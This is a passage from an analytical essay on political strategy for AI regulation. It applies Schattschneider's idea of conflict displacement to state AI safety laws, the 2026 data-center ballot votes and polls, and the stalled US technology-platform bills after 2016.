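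Anthropic took its confidential draft bill to Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill could have made it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release, and that passing it might have forestalled stronger rules. This is a critic's reading, and Anthropic promised to revise part of the draft. But any early law could forestall stronger rules, even one written by safety advocates, because legislators who have just passed a law on a subject are often reluctant to reopen it.

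Elected officials also sometimes disagree with their own states' laws. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, publicly supported the 2025 moratorium even though it threatened a Colorado law and his attorney general opposed it. A campaign that wins in a legislature therefore cannot assume that the state will defend the law in other venues.

### Two routes to one disclosure rule

Suppose a campaign wants large labs to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It could seek a statute like SB 53, or support a lawsuit and try to get the same duties into a settlement. The table uses the California bills and the Garcia case to estimate roughly how long each route takes, although Garcia sought redress for her son's death, not these duties.

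| Criterion | Statute | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A legislature can impose the duty on every large lab | A court remedies the harm in front of it, so a broad duty to publish would probably need a settlement |
| Standing | Anyone can lobby, but only the attorney general can enforce SB 53 | An injured person, or an attorney general alleging deception |
| Cost | Long lobbying against well-funded companies | High legal costs, though some lawyers take a share of the damages instead of a fee |
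| Speed | About 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047 to SB 53 taking effect | About 15 months from Garcia's complaint to an agreement to settle |
| Expertise | Definitions that will still fit next year's models | Proof that a particular product caused a particular harm |
| Spread | Every covered lab, plus states that copy the law | The parties, unless a higher court sets a precedent or rivals change out of caution |
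| Reversal | Repeal, preemption or a constitutional challenge | Hard to undo once final, but its terms may expire |

The statute is the better route to this particular rule because legislatures routinely create general duties to disclose, and it is hard to get one from a case about a single injury. The Garcia lawsuit ended in a settlement that did not create a rule for the industry, so its seemingly shorter timeline is not really comparable to the statute's. Lawsuits do have the advantage that plaintiffs can force a company to hand over internal documents, whereas SB 53 mostly relies on a lab's own account of itself.

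One route can also strengthen another. New York's act does not let private parties sue over violations, but it preserves their rights under other laws. An injured person could still sue for negligence and try to use the lab's published framework as evidence of the care it had promised to take. Labs might respond by promising less. New York limits that somewhat by requiring each framework to cover ten subjects, although labs set their own thresholds.

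### Whether state rules change what labs do nationally

Some of the effect is automatically national, because people in Ohio can also read a framework that a lab posts online for California, and a lab has little reason to test a model differently for each state. It is harder to tell how much of this the labs would have done anyway.

The largest labs were probably already doing most of the publishing that the laws require. According to the findings in New York's act, major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them disclosed enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that a developer whose system cards (the documents labs publish with new models) already contain the required information complies with that part of SB 53. New York has the same provision. The laws add a penalty for breaking a promise.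 In New York, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework commits a violation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, regards mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The penalties are modest. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A lab may worry more about an attorney general publicly accusing it of lying about safety, but nobody can tell how much this affects its decisions.

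There is better evidence that the laws influence other governments. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), Scott Singer and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois frameworks, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. In California, State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented a bill on December 7, 2026 that would go further by requiring more transparency from frontier developers and restricting some uses of computing power, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

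Evidence about the labs' own conduct will take longer. In 2027, California will start publishing anonymous, combined information about incidents, and New York will do the same in 2028. New York's individual reports are exempt from public-records requests. The Hugging Face case suggests that even a complete set of reports would leave out some incidents that people care about.

Illinois's audit requirement could provide a clearer test, since neither California nor New York has one. But Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's "SI Force", a group working on superintelligence, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. If the labs all have auditors in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of that is due to Illinois.

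## When a larger conflict takes over the issue

A campaign can win attention, choose a suitable venue and still lose control of its issue, because the people it attracts may care more about something else. Schattschneider used the term "displacement of conflict" for cases where one line of division replaces another. In November 2026 voters in dozens of American towns turned against the AI industry, but the measures they voted on were about where companies could put data centers, and none dealt with how labs test their models.

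### Why strong conflicts push out weak ones

The sociologist E. A. Ross argued that a society with a dozen divisions running in different directions may be safer than a society with only one, because the divisions weaken each other. Schattschneider replied in his 1957 address that this assumes all conflicts are about equally intense. If some are much stronger, people find that "what they want more becomes the enemy of what they want less," and they set aside their smaller quarrels to stay united in the larger one.

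He concluded that opponents are less of a threat to a growing conflict than a flank attack, in which bigger and often unrelated conflicts draw away the public's attention and loyalty. An industry facing demands for regulation may not need to win the argument if the public is preoccupied with a war or a jump in prices.

People can also displace one conflict with another on purpose. Schattschneider's main American example in *The Semisovereign People* was the 1890s, when a movement of poor farmers threatened conservatives in several regions. Southern conservatives revived Civil War hostilities, and for a generation American politics divided more by region than by wealth.

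In *The Displacement of Conflicts* he drew a diagram of two lines crossing the same community. A shift from one line to the other turns some allies into opponents and some opponents into allies, even if nobody changes their mind. The invented numbers below place 100 people in the four parts of such a diagram:

| | Limit data centers | Build data centers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require model testing | 20 | 35 | 55 |
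| Do not require it | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

If the dispute is about required testing, supporters of testing win by 55 to 45. If it shifts to data centers, the people who want limits on them win by the same margin, but 35 of those 55 oppose required testing. Those 35 were on the losing side of the testing dispute, so they have good reason to keep the argument on data centers.

Anthropic belongs in the top right cell. It backed California's law on frontier AI, but it also needs computing power. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists a 6,400-megawatt site under construction in Texas that will mostly serve Anthropic. The company can be a partial ally to a campaign for testing, but not to one against data centers.

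Schattschneider's claim that stronger conflicts prevail is true by definition if the stronger conflict is whichever one prevails. Testing the claim requires a separate measure of strength, such as how many people rank an issue first.

### Winning the vote and losing the demand

In the opening example, thirty newcomers joined twelve insiders and the challengers won by 23 to 19. Suppose the three challengers who began the fight wanted independent testing of AI models. Six newcomers joined them for the same reason, but the other 14 joined to limit data centers. The supporters of testing are on the winning side, but they are now outnumbered 14 to 9 within it. If the coalition can make only one demand, it will probably be for limits on data centers.

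The industry could then offer to build somewhere else, which would satisfy the 14 at little cost. If those 14 dropped out, the nine supporters of testing would face 19 opponents and be ten behind, compared with only six behind before the founders recruited anyone.

The founders have some leverage because the 14 cannot beat the industry's 19 alone and need at least six of the other nine. The founders can therefore insist that one bill include both demands, but they have to do so before the vote and before the industry makes the 14 an offer they prefer.

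### The data-center votes of November 2026

Opposition to data centers grew quickly. In a September 2025 Heatmap poll cited in Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), the public was evenly split, with 44% supporting them. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose by about two to one to restrict future projects. Katzenberger's *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (2026) described the vote as the first of its kind. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers by 86% to 14%, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

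Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reported for the election site Ballotpedia that the side favoring limits on data centers won 40 of 41 local contests on November 3. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large industrial projects. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 measures, with the same single exception, and found that the side favoring limits took 73% of about 260,000 votes.

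The restrictive side did better when the question was concrete. By Lundry's figures, it averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether people wanted data centers at all, 79% in votes on a specific project, and only 51% (57% without Harwood) on five measures that set up a procedure without mentioning data centers. Five measures are too few to prove much, but the pattern is discouraging for a campaign about model testing, which is also a procedure.

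These towns were not a random sample. In Wilmington, Ohio, for example, the question reached the ballot because residents had gathered enough signatures. But polls suggest the opposition was widespread. In NBC News's exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a new data center in their community. CBS News also found 76% opposed, including 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans.

NBC also asked how much the subject had affected people's votes for Congress. It was a crucial factor for 23% and a major one for another 33%, or 56% in total. Lundry and Stanciuc both give the subject as "AI and data centers", while Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) gives it as "AI data centers". With the first wording, a voter worried about chatbots would have given the same answer as one worried about water, while the second wording covers only the buildings. Either way, the 56% does not measure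 support for rules on models.

The figure is also much higher than the results of polls that made people choose one issue. Lundry compares several of these polls, Reason cites an earlier one from NBC, and Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the head of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm:

| Poll | What voters had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | Rate the subject as a factor in their vote | 56% crucial or major |
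| AP Voter Poll | Rate the subject as a factor in their vote | About 25% crucial |
| NBC News, October | Name the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| TrueDot, October | Name the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | Name what drove their vote | 1% |

An experiment in TrueDot's survey helps explain the gap. The survey asked a randomly chosen half of respondents how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced them, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". The other half was first asked whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% said yes. OpenAI paid for the survey, which is a reason for caution, but the random assignment makes the difference hard to dismiss.

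The dispute over data centers was part of a larger conflict. In NBC's exit poll, 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living. Lundry argues that the election was about affordability, and that people voted against data centers partly because they could not vote against grocery prices. If he is right, concern about the cost of living drove much of the data-center dispute, and model testing was a minor issue within it.

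### What opponents of data centers want

TrueDot asked voters what worried them most about data centers. Higher electricity bills came first at 23%, followed by harms from AI and strain on the power grid at 15% each, and water use at 13%. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reported in April that many Americans cared more about how a data center would affect life in their community than about their power bills. The two polls differ on which local problem matters most, but neither suggests that the risks of AI models are the main concern.

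Other harms from AI do worry people. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) covered an AP-NORC poll in which concern about AI's environmental effects had grown over the past year. Mills quotes a campaign adviser who heard young union members in Michigan worry about their careers. Both concerns fit the message experiments of 2025 and early 2026, in which jobs and the environment moved people far more than extinction did.

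Many voters want rules of some kind, but the word covers different things. In July 2026 ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked 2,202 registered voters to choose the statement closest to their view:

| Statement, shortened | Share |
|---|---|
| Communities should support building data centers | 14% |
| Data centers should disclose energy use and follow stronger rules protecting residents | 42% |
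| Communities should limit their construction | 29% |
| Not sure | 15% |

The most popular answer called for regulating buildings and their energy use, so a lab could meet every requirement and still release an untested model.

There is separate evidence of support for regulating the companies. Cygnal's respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on. Stanciuc also cites earlier polls in which voters in Iowa and Ohio prioritized AI safety over winning the AI race. Many opponents of data centers would therefore probably support model testing if asked, even if few would campaign for it.

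Politicians have mostly responded to the local demands. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Governor Greg Abbott in Texas, promised a moratorium on data centers until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, none of which concern AI models.

The industry may also be able to settle the local dispute separately. In an early 2026 survey of 5,428 people, reported in Climate Power's *POLLING MEMO* (2026), voters supported data centers that run on clean energy by 25 points. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy, and opinion has hardened since then, so the true margin may be smaller now. But an offer of clean power and lower bills could still win over many opponents.

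Limits on data centers could nonetheless slow frontier AI. According to Stanciuc, Goldman Sachs estimated that the states likely to restrict them hold about 45% of planned US capacity. The new alliance might therefore satisfy someone who mainly wants slower progress, but learning what a model can do before its release would still require a testing law.

Model testing never had much public attention for data centers to take away. Data centers are more likely to displace testing in legislatures, where a politician who wants credit for standing up to the AI industry can now get it by voting on land use instead of testing. Even so, all three of the main frontier AI proposals in Congress included testing in early December.

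### How a new issue becomes partisan

In American politics, the party divide is the larger conflict most likely to take over a new issue. Jacobson and colleagues studied how this happened to early AI policy in the states. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 from 44 states replied. They also traced the debates over AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

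Of the legislators who answered, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed about methods, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans supporting formal government regulation. Many Republicans preferred looser oversight.

The researchers identified four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to. Illinois is an example of the first two. In 2019 both parties supported a law that required employers to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity.

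Participants and policy areas mattered more in Colorado. A 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing set insurers and chambers of commerce against their usual opponents, consumer and civil rights groups, and passed on a party-line vote. A facial recognition bill the next year won more Republican support, even though it was fairly strict. Six academics backed it, the developers were poorly organized, and it covered schools as well as the police, so legislators did not treat it purely as a fight about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of choice "subsystem shopping", in which advocates attach a new issue to the policy area where it has the best chance.

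These findings fit Schattschneider's account well, because AI became partisan when legislators began to see it as part of an older and stronger conflict. But only about 2% of the legislators answered the survey, the researchers studied only bills that became law, and all of this happened before most people had used a chatbot.

The data-center dispute had not become fully partisan by the end of 2026. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told Mills's panel that Democratic and Republican areas differed little in the local votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed having one nearby and still voted for their own party. Reason reported that Democrats who emphasized data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, perhaps because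 Republican candidates had turned against data centers too.

Other evidence suggests that the parties are separating on data centers. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia included hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that a poll for Climate Power found Democrats with a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* reports that support for building more of them fell when the question mentioned President Trump. The industry has some reason to resist this division, and the two rival networks of AI campaign committees each have an arm for each party. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs'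 biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, says these networks help to account for $79 million in spending.

If data centers become a Democratic issue, a Republican who favors testing frontier models may start to see a testing bill as part of the Democrats' campaign.

### When a larger conflict helps a smaller demand

A larger conflict can also help a smaller demand become law. In 2019 Idaho became the first state to pass a law on AI in pretrial risk assessment, the use of software to estimate whether a defendant can safely go free before trial. Bail reformers wanted such tools to replace much of the cash bail system, which threatened the companies that insure bail bonds. Jeff Clayton, the director of those companies' trade association, was central to drafting and amending the bill.

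The resulting law passed unanimously and opened all documents about the tools to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. People who worried about secret algorithms got a strong transparency rule with the help of an industry that was mainly protecting its business. But they lost the original bill's requirement of proof that the tools were free of bias, which the sponsor dropped to win votes. A representative of Idaho's defense lawyers objected that the bill stood in the way of bail reform, which would have corrected a more serious unfairness.

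The opponents of the Calvert Cliffs reactor benefited from a larger conflict too, since widespread concern about the environment had produced the law they sued under. In both cases the smaller demand succeeded because the text of a law covered it. Public anger about data centers could help the demand for model testing in the same way, but only if the anger produced a general power to inspect AI companies.

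### Signs of displacement and ways to limit it

Several changes suggest that a larger conflict is taking over:

- New supporters give a different reason for joining, which organizers can learn by asking them when they sign up.
- The original demand disappears from speeches, pledges or successive drafts of a bill.
- Opponents offer the newcomers something that would satisfy them without meeting the original demand.
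- Earlier allies begin to oppose what the campaign now asks for.
- Legislators start to vote by party on details that used to divide them in other ways.

The first sign is common in healthy coalitions and means little by itself. The second is more serious, and anyone can check for it by comparing documents. When the third appears, the founders may have only days to respond.

Besides getting their demand into the bill early, the founders can ask their allies not to settle separately. But a town is unlikely to refuse a good offer from a developer for the sake of a testing law.

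A shared demand would be more reliable. In TrueDot's survey, 28% of voters said that politicians' failure to listen had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centers themselves. Requiring AI companies to disclose their plans before officials approve them might appeal to both groups, if the disclosures covered the risks of models as well as water and electricity.

Some campaigners will prefer to keep the issues apart, with separate bills, sponsors from both parties and academic witnesses. Leicht goes further and argues against raising AI's salience at all. Separation protects the original demand from the data-center dispute, but in the example it leaves nine people facing 19. It therefore works much better in a committee or an agency, where a few well-placed supporters can be enough, than in a popular vote.

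## When attention does not become law: technology platforms after 2016

Even a campaign that keeps control of its issue can stall between public attention and a binding rule. Google, Amazon, Apple and Facebook (now Meta) have faced hostile coverage, hearings and polls for most of the past decade, a backlash journalists named the techlash. Members of Congress wrote many bills in response but passed very few. States and courts did more, but most of their results came late. The case is a hard test of the strategy because the challengers had a damaging policy image to work with, plenty of attention, allies in both parties and a wide choice of venues.

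### How the platforms' image changed

Before the 2016 election, most American politicians treated the platforms as a national success. A year after the election, Facebook told Congress that posts from a Russian propaganda operation might have reached 126 million people. In March 2018, the *Observer* and the *New York Times* reported how Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on Facebook users. About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz, and Facebook's rules at the time let its developer collect their friends' data too, for a total of as many as 87 million people. Nobody has shown that the data changed many votes, but the story made an abstract worry about privacy easy to understand.

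Technology coverage turned from admiring to critical in 2017, according to Nirit Weiss-Blatt's study of technology journalism, *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication* (2021). The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that technology companies had a positive effect on the country also fell, from 71% in 2015 to 50% in 2019. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, first testified before Congress in April 2018 and had done so eight times by January 2024.

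Support for regulation was less steady. Pew found that 51% of Americans wanted more regulation of large technology companies in 2018, 56% in 2021 and only 44% in 2022, with the steepest drop among Republicans. By then the Honest Ads Act, the first bill to come out of the backlash, had already stalled. The bill, introduced in October 2017, would have required platforms to disclose who paid for political advertising, but it never became law.

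### California's privacy law and the threat of a ballot vote

California passed a privacy law little more than three months after the Cambridge Analytica reports, largely because the industry feared a ballot initiative more. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had spent about $3 million on the initiative, which would let people see what companies knew about them and stop the sale of that information. Google, Facebook and several telecommunications companies had each contributed $200,000 to fight it. Facebook withdrew from that effort in the week Zuckerberg first testified, and Mactaggart's campaign later submitted about 629,000 signatures, far more than it needed.

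Alastair Mactaggart offered to withdraw his California privacy initiative if legislators passed an acceptable law by June 28, 2018, the last day he could do so. Legislators settled the text in about a week and passed it without a dissenting vote, and the governor signed it on the final day. The companies disliked the law but preferred it to the initiative. The initiative would have let people sue over many kinds of violation, while the law restricted private lawsuits mostly to data breaches. Legislators could also amend the law by a simple majority, whereas amending the initiative would have required a 70% vote.

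An invented example shows why the threat worked. Suppose the statute would cost the industry 60 and the initiative, if it passed, would cost 100. The industry should accept the statute if it thinks the initiative has more than a 60% chance of passing. Without an initiative, defeating the statute would leave no law and no cost, so the industry would do best to oppose every bill. Public anger raised the odds that the initiative would pass, and the fixed deadline meant the anger had to last only until June.

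A ballot initiative needs a wealthy sponsor, and companies can use one too. In November 2020 Californians approved a second privacy initiative from Mactaggart, which created an agency to enforce the rules. They also approved Proposition 22, which exempted Uber, Lyft and other companies from a state law that would have made many of their drivers employees. Those companies had spent about $200 million supporting it.

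California's privacy law has continued to grow. Since August 2026, companies that trade in personal data have had to process deletion requests that Californians make through a single state website. About twenty states now have general privacy laws, although many of them copied a weaker model from Virginia. A federal bill cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022 but never reached the floor. California's law had created opponents of the federal bill. State officials objected that the bill would override it, and Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and a Californian, shared the concern.

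### The antitrust bills that never got a vote

The antitrust campaign had no such deadline. A House subcommittee investigated Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google for 16 months and published its findings in October 2020. The campaign came to center on two bills. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products over those of businesses that depended on them. The Open App Markets Act would have loosened Apple's and Google's control over app stores. In early 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the first by 16 votes to 6 and the second by 20 to 2.

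Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, did not bring either bill to the floor. Sponsors said they had the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but Schumer doubted it, and without a vote nobody can check. The delay also spared senators from taking a public position, which several may have welcomed.

The bills' supporters also wanted different things. In June 2022 four Democratic senators asked for changes to the first bill because they feared companies could be sued for removing hateful posts. Some Republican supporters liked that possibility because they thought platforms discriminated against conservatives. An amendment that satisfied the Democrats might have lost Republican votes.

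Congress did pass two smaller measures that December. One raised the fees for reviewing large mergers, and the other helped state attorneys general keep their antitrust lawsuits in the courts they chose. Sponsors reintroduced the two main bills in later years, but neither has become law.

### A 91 to 3 vote and no law

Child safety looked like a better issue. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave the *Wall Street Journal* internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in February 2022. Its main provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders.

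Early opponents included LGBTQ groups, which feared that conservative state officials would use the duty to suppress material about gender and sexuality. The sponsors narrowed the bill and gave enforcement of the duty to the FTC, and several of these groups dropped their opposition. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 on July 30, 2024, as part of a wider package. A House committee approved a different version that September, but Speaker Mike Johnson, who cited concerns about free speech, never held a floor vote. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

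In the next Congress, the House passed a bill but remained as far from agreement with the Senate as before. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 on June 29, 2026, under a procedure that required two-thirds of those voting, or 256. The package calls for "reasonable policies" by platforms against harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, but omits the duty of care. Blumenthal had already called the revised House text "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

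On August 5 a Senate committee unanimously approved KOSA, as Hagen (2026) reports in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. The committee advanced three other child-safety bills the same day, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The House and Senate had not agreed on a law by early December, and unfinished bills expire in January. Although most senators in 2024 and most House members in 2026 voted for a bill to protect children online, the rule the original campaigners wanted has not become law.

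Some of the disagreement is about substance. One law professor told opponents of the House bill that it would shield companies now facing lawsuits over harm to children. Free-speech groups object to both approaches, and Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that platforms will check everyone's age to avoid liability, even if no clause requires it. In a June 2026 article on Techdirt, he also criticized House leaders for moving a dozen bills together through a rushed procedure.

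### What the lawsuits achieved

Enforcement began in 2019, when the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion over privacy failures that included Cambridge Analytica. The fine was a record for a privacy case but equaled only about 7% of the company's revenue that year.

The federal government then brought two large antitrust cases in late 2020, with different results:

| Case | Ruling | What followed |
|---|---|---|
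| Justice Department and states against Google, over search | August 2024: Google illegally maintained a monopoly | In September 2025 the judge banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some data, but let it keep its Chrome browser. Both sides appealed in early 2026 |
| FTC against Meta, over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp | November 2025: the FTC failed to prove a current monopoly | The FTC appealed in January 2026 |

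A second judge ruled in April 2025 that Google had also monopolized parts of the market for advertising technology.

A company that benefits from delay in Congress can also benefit from it in court, and time helped the defendants in both cases in the table. The FTC had to show that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the ruling, and by then the judge considered TikTok and YouTube serious rivals. In the search case, the judge cited the rise of AI chatbots as one reason for a milder remedy.

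Cases about children moved the industry further. Section 230, the 1996 law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, was the usual obstacle. Lawyers for a 20-year-old woman in Los Angeles avoided it by suing over design, such as autoplaying videos. In March 2026 a jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her and awarded $6 million, half of it as punishment. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) notes that the verdict could influence thousands of similar cases. Both companies appealed in July.

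The states' case against Meta began with the same 2021 newspaper stories that led to KOSA. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) traces the suit to an investigation by attorneys general from both parties after those stories. They sued in 2023, and the trial opened in Oakland on August 18, 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, testified that the company's internal studies had found much more harm than it admitted in public (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). Meta settled on August 26, before Zuckerberg was due to testify, and the judge approved the agreement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

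The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms. Users under 18 are limited to two hours a day and blocked from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also hide "like" counts from minors and accept an independent auditor. These duties are more specific than KOSA's and cover 47 states.

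The payment is less impressive relative to Meta's size. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (2026). That averages $1.21 billion a year, or about 0.6% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. If rivals accept similar rules, Meta will pay a further $5 billion and the daily limit will fall to one hour. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to join, arguing that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. Meta is right about that, and it also has a commercial interest in not losing those teenagers to competitors.

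The states outside the agreement also used the courts. Texas settled separately for $1 billion, Florida was still suing, and New Mexico won a $25 billion judgment in a data privacy case (Keller, 2026, *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*). Most of the states that settled also divided $459 million for claims dating back to the Cambridge Analytica scandal eight years earlier.

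Keller thinks that officials are using these settlements to obtain rules that the First Amendment would stop a legislature from imposing, and that affected users, including children, have no real chance to object. She found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. TikTok's later agreement with Alabama is similar in that the state received $116.2 million at once and will get another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle. The parties filed the agreement at 4:30 on a Friday afternoon, in an unsearchable format.

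Her criticism is strong, and it complicates the idea that widening a conflict opens policymaking. Public anger gave the attorneys general their bargaining power, but a small group of officials and company lawyers then wrote the rules in private. The access test from the budget talks at Andrews Air Force Base would give a similar result. Keller's legal argument is less certain, since companies may agree to many things that a government could not order.

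### Which explanation fits which failure

No single cause accounts for all the failures in Congress. The closest fit for each is probably this:

| Failure | Main explanation | Contributing cause |
|---|---|---|
| Federal privacy law, 2022 | Disagreement about the remedy, especially whether to override state laws | Control of the House calendar |
| Antitrust bills, 2022 | Control of the Senate calendar | Lobbying and users' attachment to the services |
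| KOSA, 2024 | Control of the House calendar | Disagreement about free speech |
| KOSA, 2025–26 | Disagreement between the chambers about the duty of care | Too little time left before bills expire |
| Changes to Section 230 on political speech | Party division | Free-speech law |

Lobbying is the most popular explanation. Meta and Amazon each spent roughly $20 million on federal lobbying in 2021, and the industry also paid for a large advertising campaign against the antitrust bills. But companies lobbied against KOSA too and lost in the Senate by 88 votes. Their money probably mattered most where one leader controlled the schedule, because a company then had to persuade only that leader to wait, rather than half a chamber to vote no. A photograph in Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) shows Zuckerberg leaving a meeting in Senate Majority Leader John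 Thune's office on March 26, 2026, the day after the Los Angeles verdict. The photograph is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show what Thune did in response.

Control of the legislative calendar also explains why counting the supporters gained by expanding a conflict can mislead. In the Senate, the newcomers overwhelmingly backed the challengers, and 91 senators voted for the bill. The House Speaker then blocked it by refusing to schedule a vote. This is close to a nondecision, since no House member had to vote against the bill.

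Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, use **platform power** to mean the influence of large companies that set the terms on which consumers reach goods, services and information. Politicians defer to these companies because so many people rely on them and may resent any rule that makes the service worse. Unlike lobbying, users' loyalty can deter a politician before anyone asks for a favor. Companies can also mobilize that loyalty. When New York City considered limiting Uber's cars in 2015, Uber added a mock feature to its app that showed riders long waits under the mayor's plan, and the city backed down.

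Culpepper and Thelen's theory fits the antitrust bills quite well, because opponents warned that the bills would harm Amazon's fast delivery and Google's maps. It fits child safety badly, although parents who used Instagram themselves still supported limits on it. Culpepper and Thelen would expect that support, since they argue that platform power weakens when people think as citizens instead of as customers.

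TikTok is a harder case for the theory. In March 2024 it told its roughly 170 million American users to call Congress and oppose a bill that would force its Chinese owner to sell the app. Many did, and a House committee approved the bill that day, 50 to 0. Members took the calls as proof that TikTok had the influence they feared. The bill became law within seven weeks as part of a foreign aid package. Leaders of both parties wanted the law and agreed on a remedy, which suggests that loyal users can delay legislation when Congress is divided but can't stop it once both parties agree.

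**Party division** only partly explains why attention has not become law. Both parties distrust the platforms, and the antitrust and child-safety bills had sponsors from each. Division matters most for rules about speech, because many Republicans want platforms to remove fewer posts and many Democrats want them to remove more. Drawing more angry people into the conflict on both sides does not settle that dispute.

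### Europe and Australia as tests

Europeans use the same services and faced much the same scandals. The European Union adopted its main privacy law in 2016, before most of the backlash. In July 2022, when the American antitrust bills had yet to receive a vote, the European Parliament voted 588 to 11 for the Digital Markets Act, which imposes similar duties on the largest platforms. Regulators fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the act in April 2025. The companies had lobbied hard in Brussels too, so neither lobbying nor dependence on the platforms is enough to stop a law.

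Australia moved faster still. Its government introduced a bill setting a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts on November 21, 2024, and parliament passed it about a week later with the support of both main parties. The Senate's inquiry gave the public one day to comment. The limit took effect in December 2025, and companies had removed about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January, though that figure doesn't show how many children got around the limit or whether any of them were better off.

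Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California* describes how Google used its own services to turn Australians against a law that would make it pay for news. Parliament passed an amended version in 2021 anyway.

These comparisons suggest that American institutions are a large part of the reason attention has not become law. A federal bill must get through committee, get a place on the calendar, usually win 60 votes in the Senate, pass the House with the same text and be signed by the president. A bill with an 80% chance at each of six such steps would have a 26% chance overall (0.8⁶). Once enacted, a law can still be challenged under the First Amendment, and judges have blocked several state laws on children's use of the internet.

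Institutions are not the only difference, because European and Australian politicians were mostly regulating foreign companies, which have fewer workers and investors among their voters. The British case also weakens the institutional explanation. British governments usually control parliament, but the Online Safety Act still took four and a half years to go from the first formal proposals to law in 2023, partly because of disputes over free speech. California acted quickly once the initiative had made inaction risky, even though the companies were based in the state. A deadline that the industry fears may therefore matter as much as the number of steps needed to pass a law.

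### How long to wait before calling it a failure

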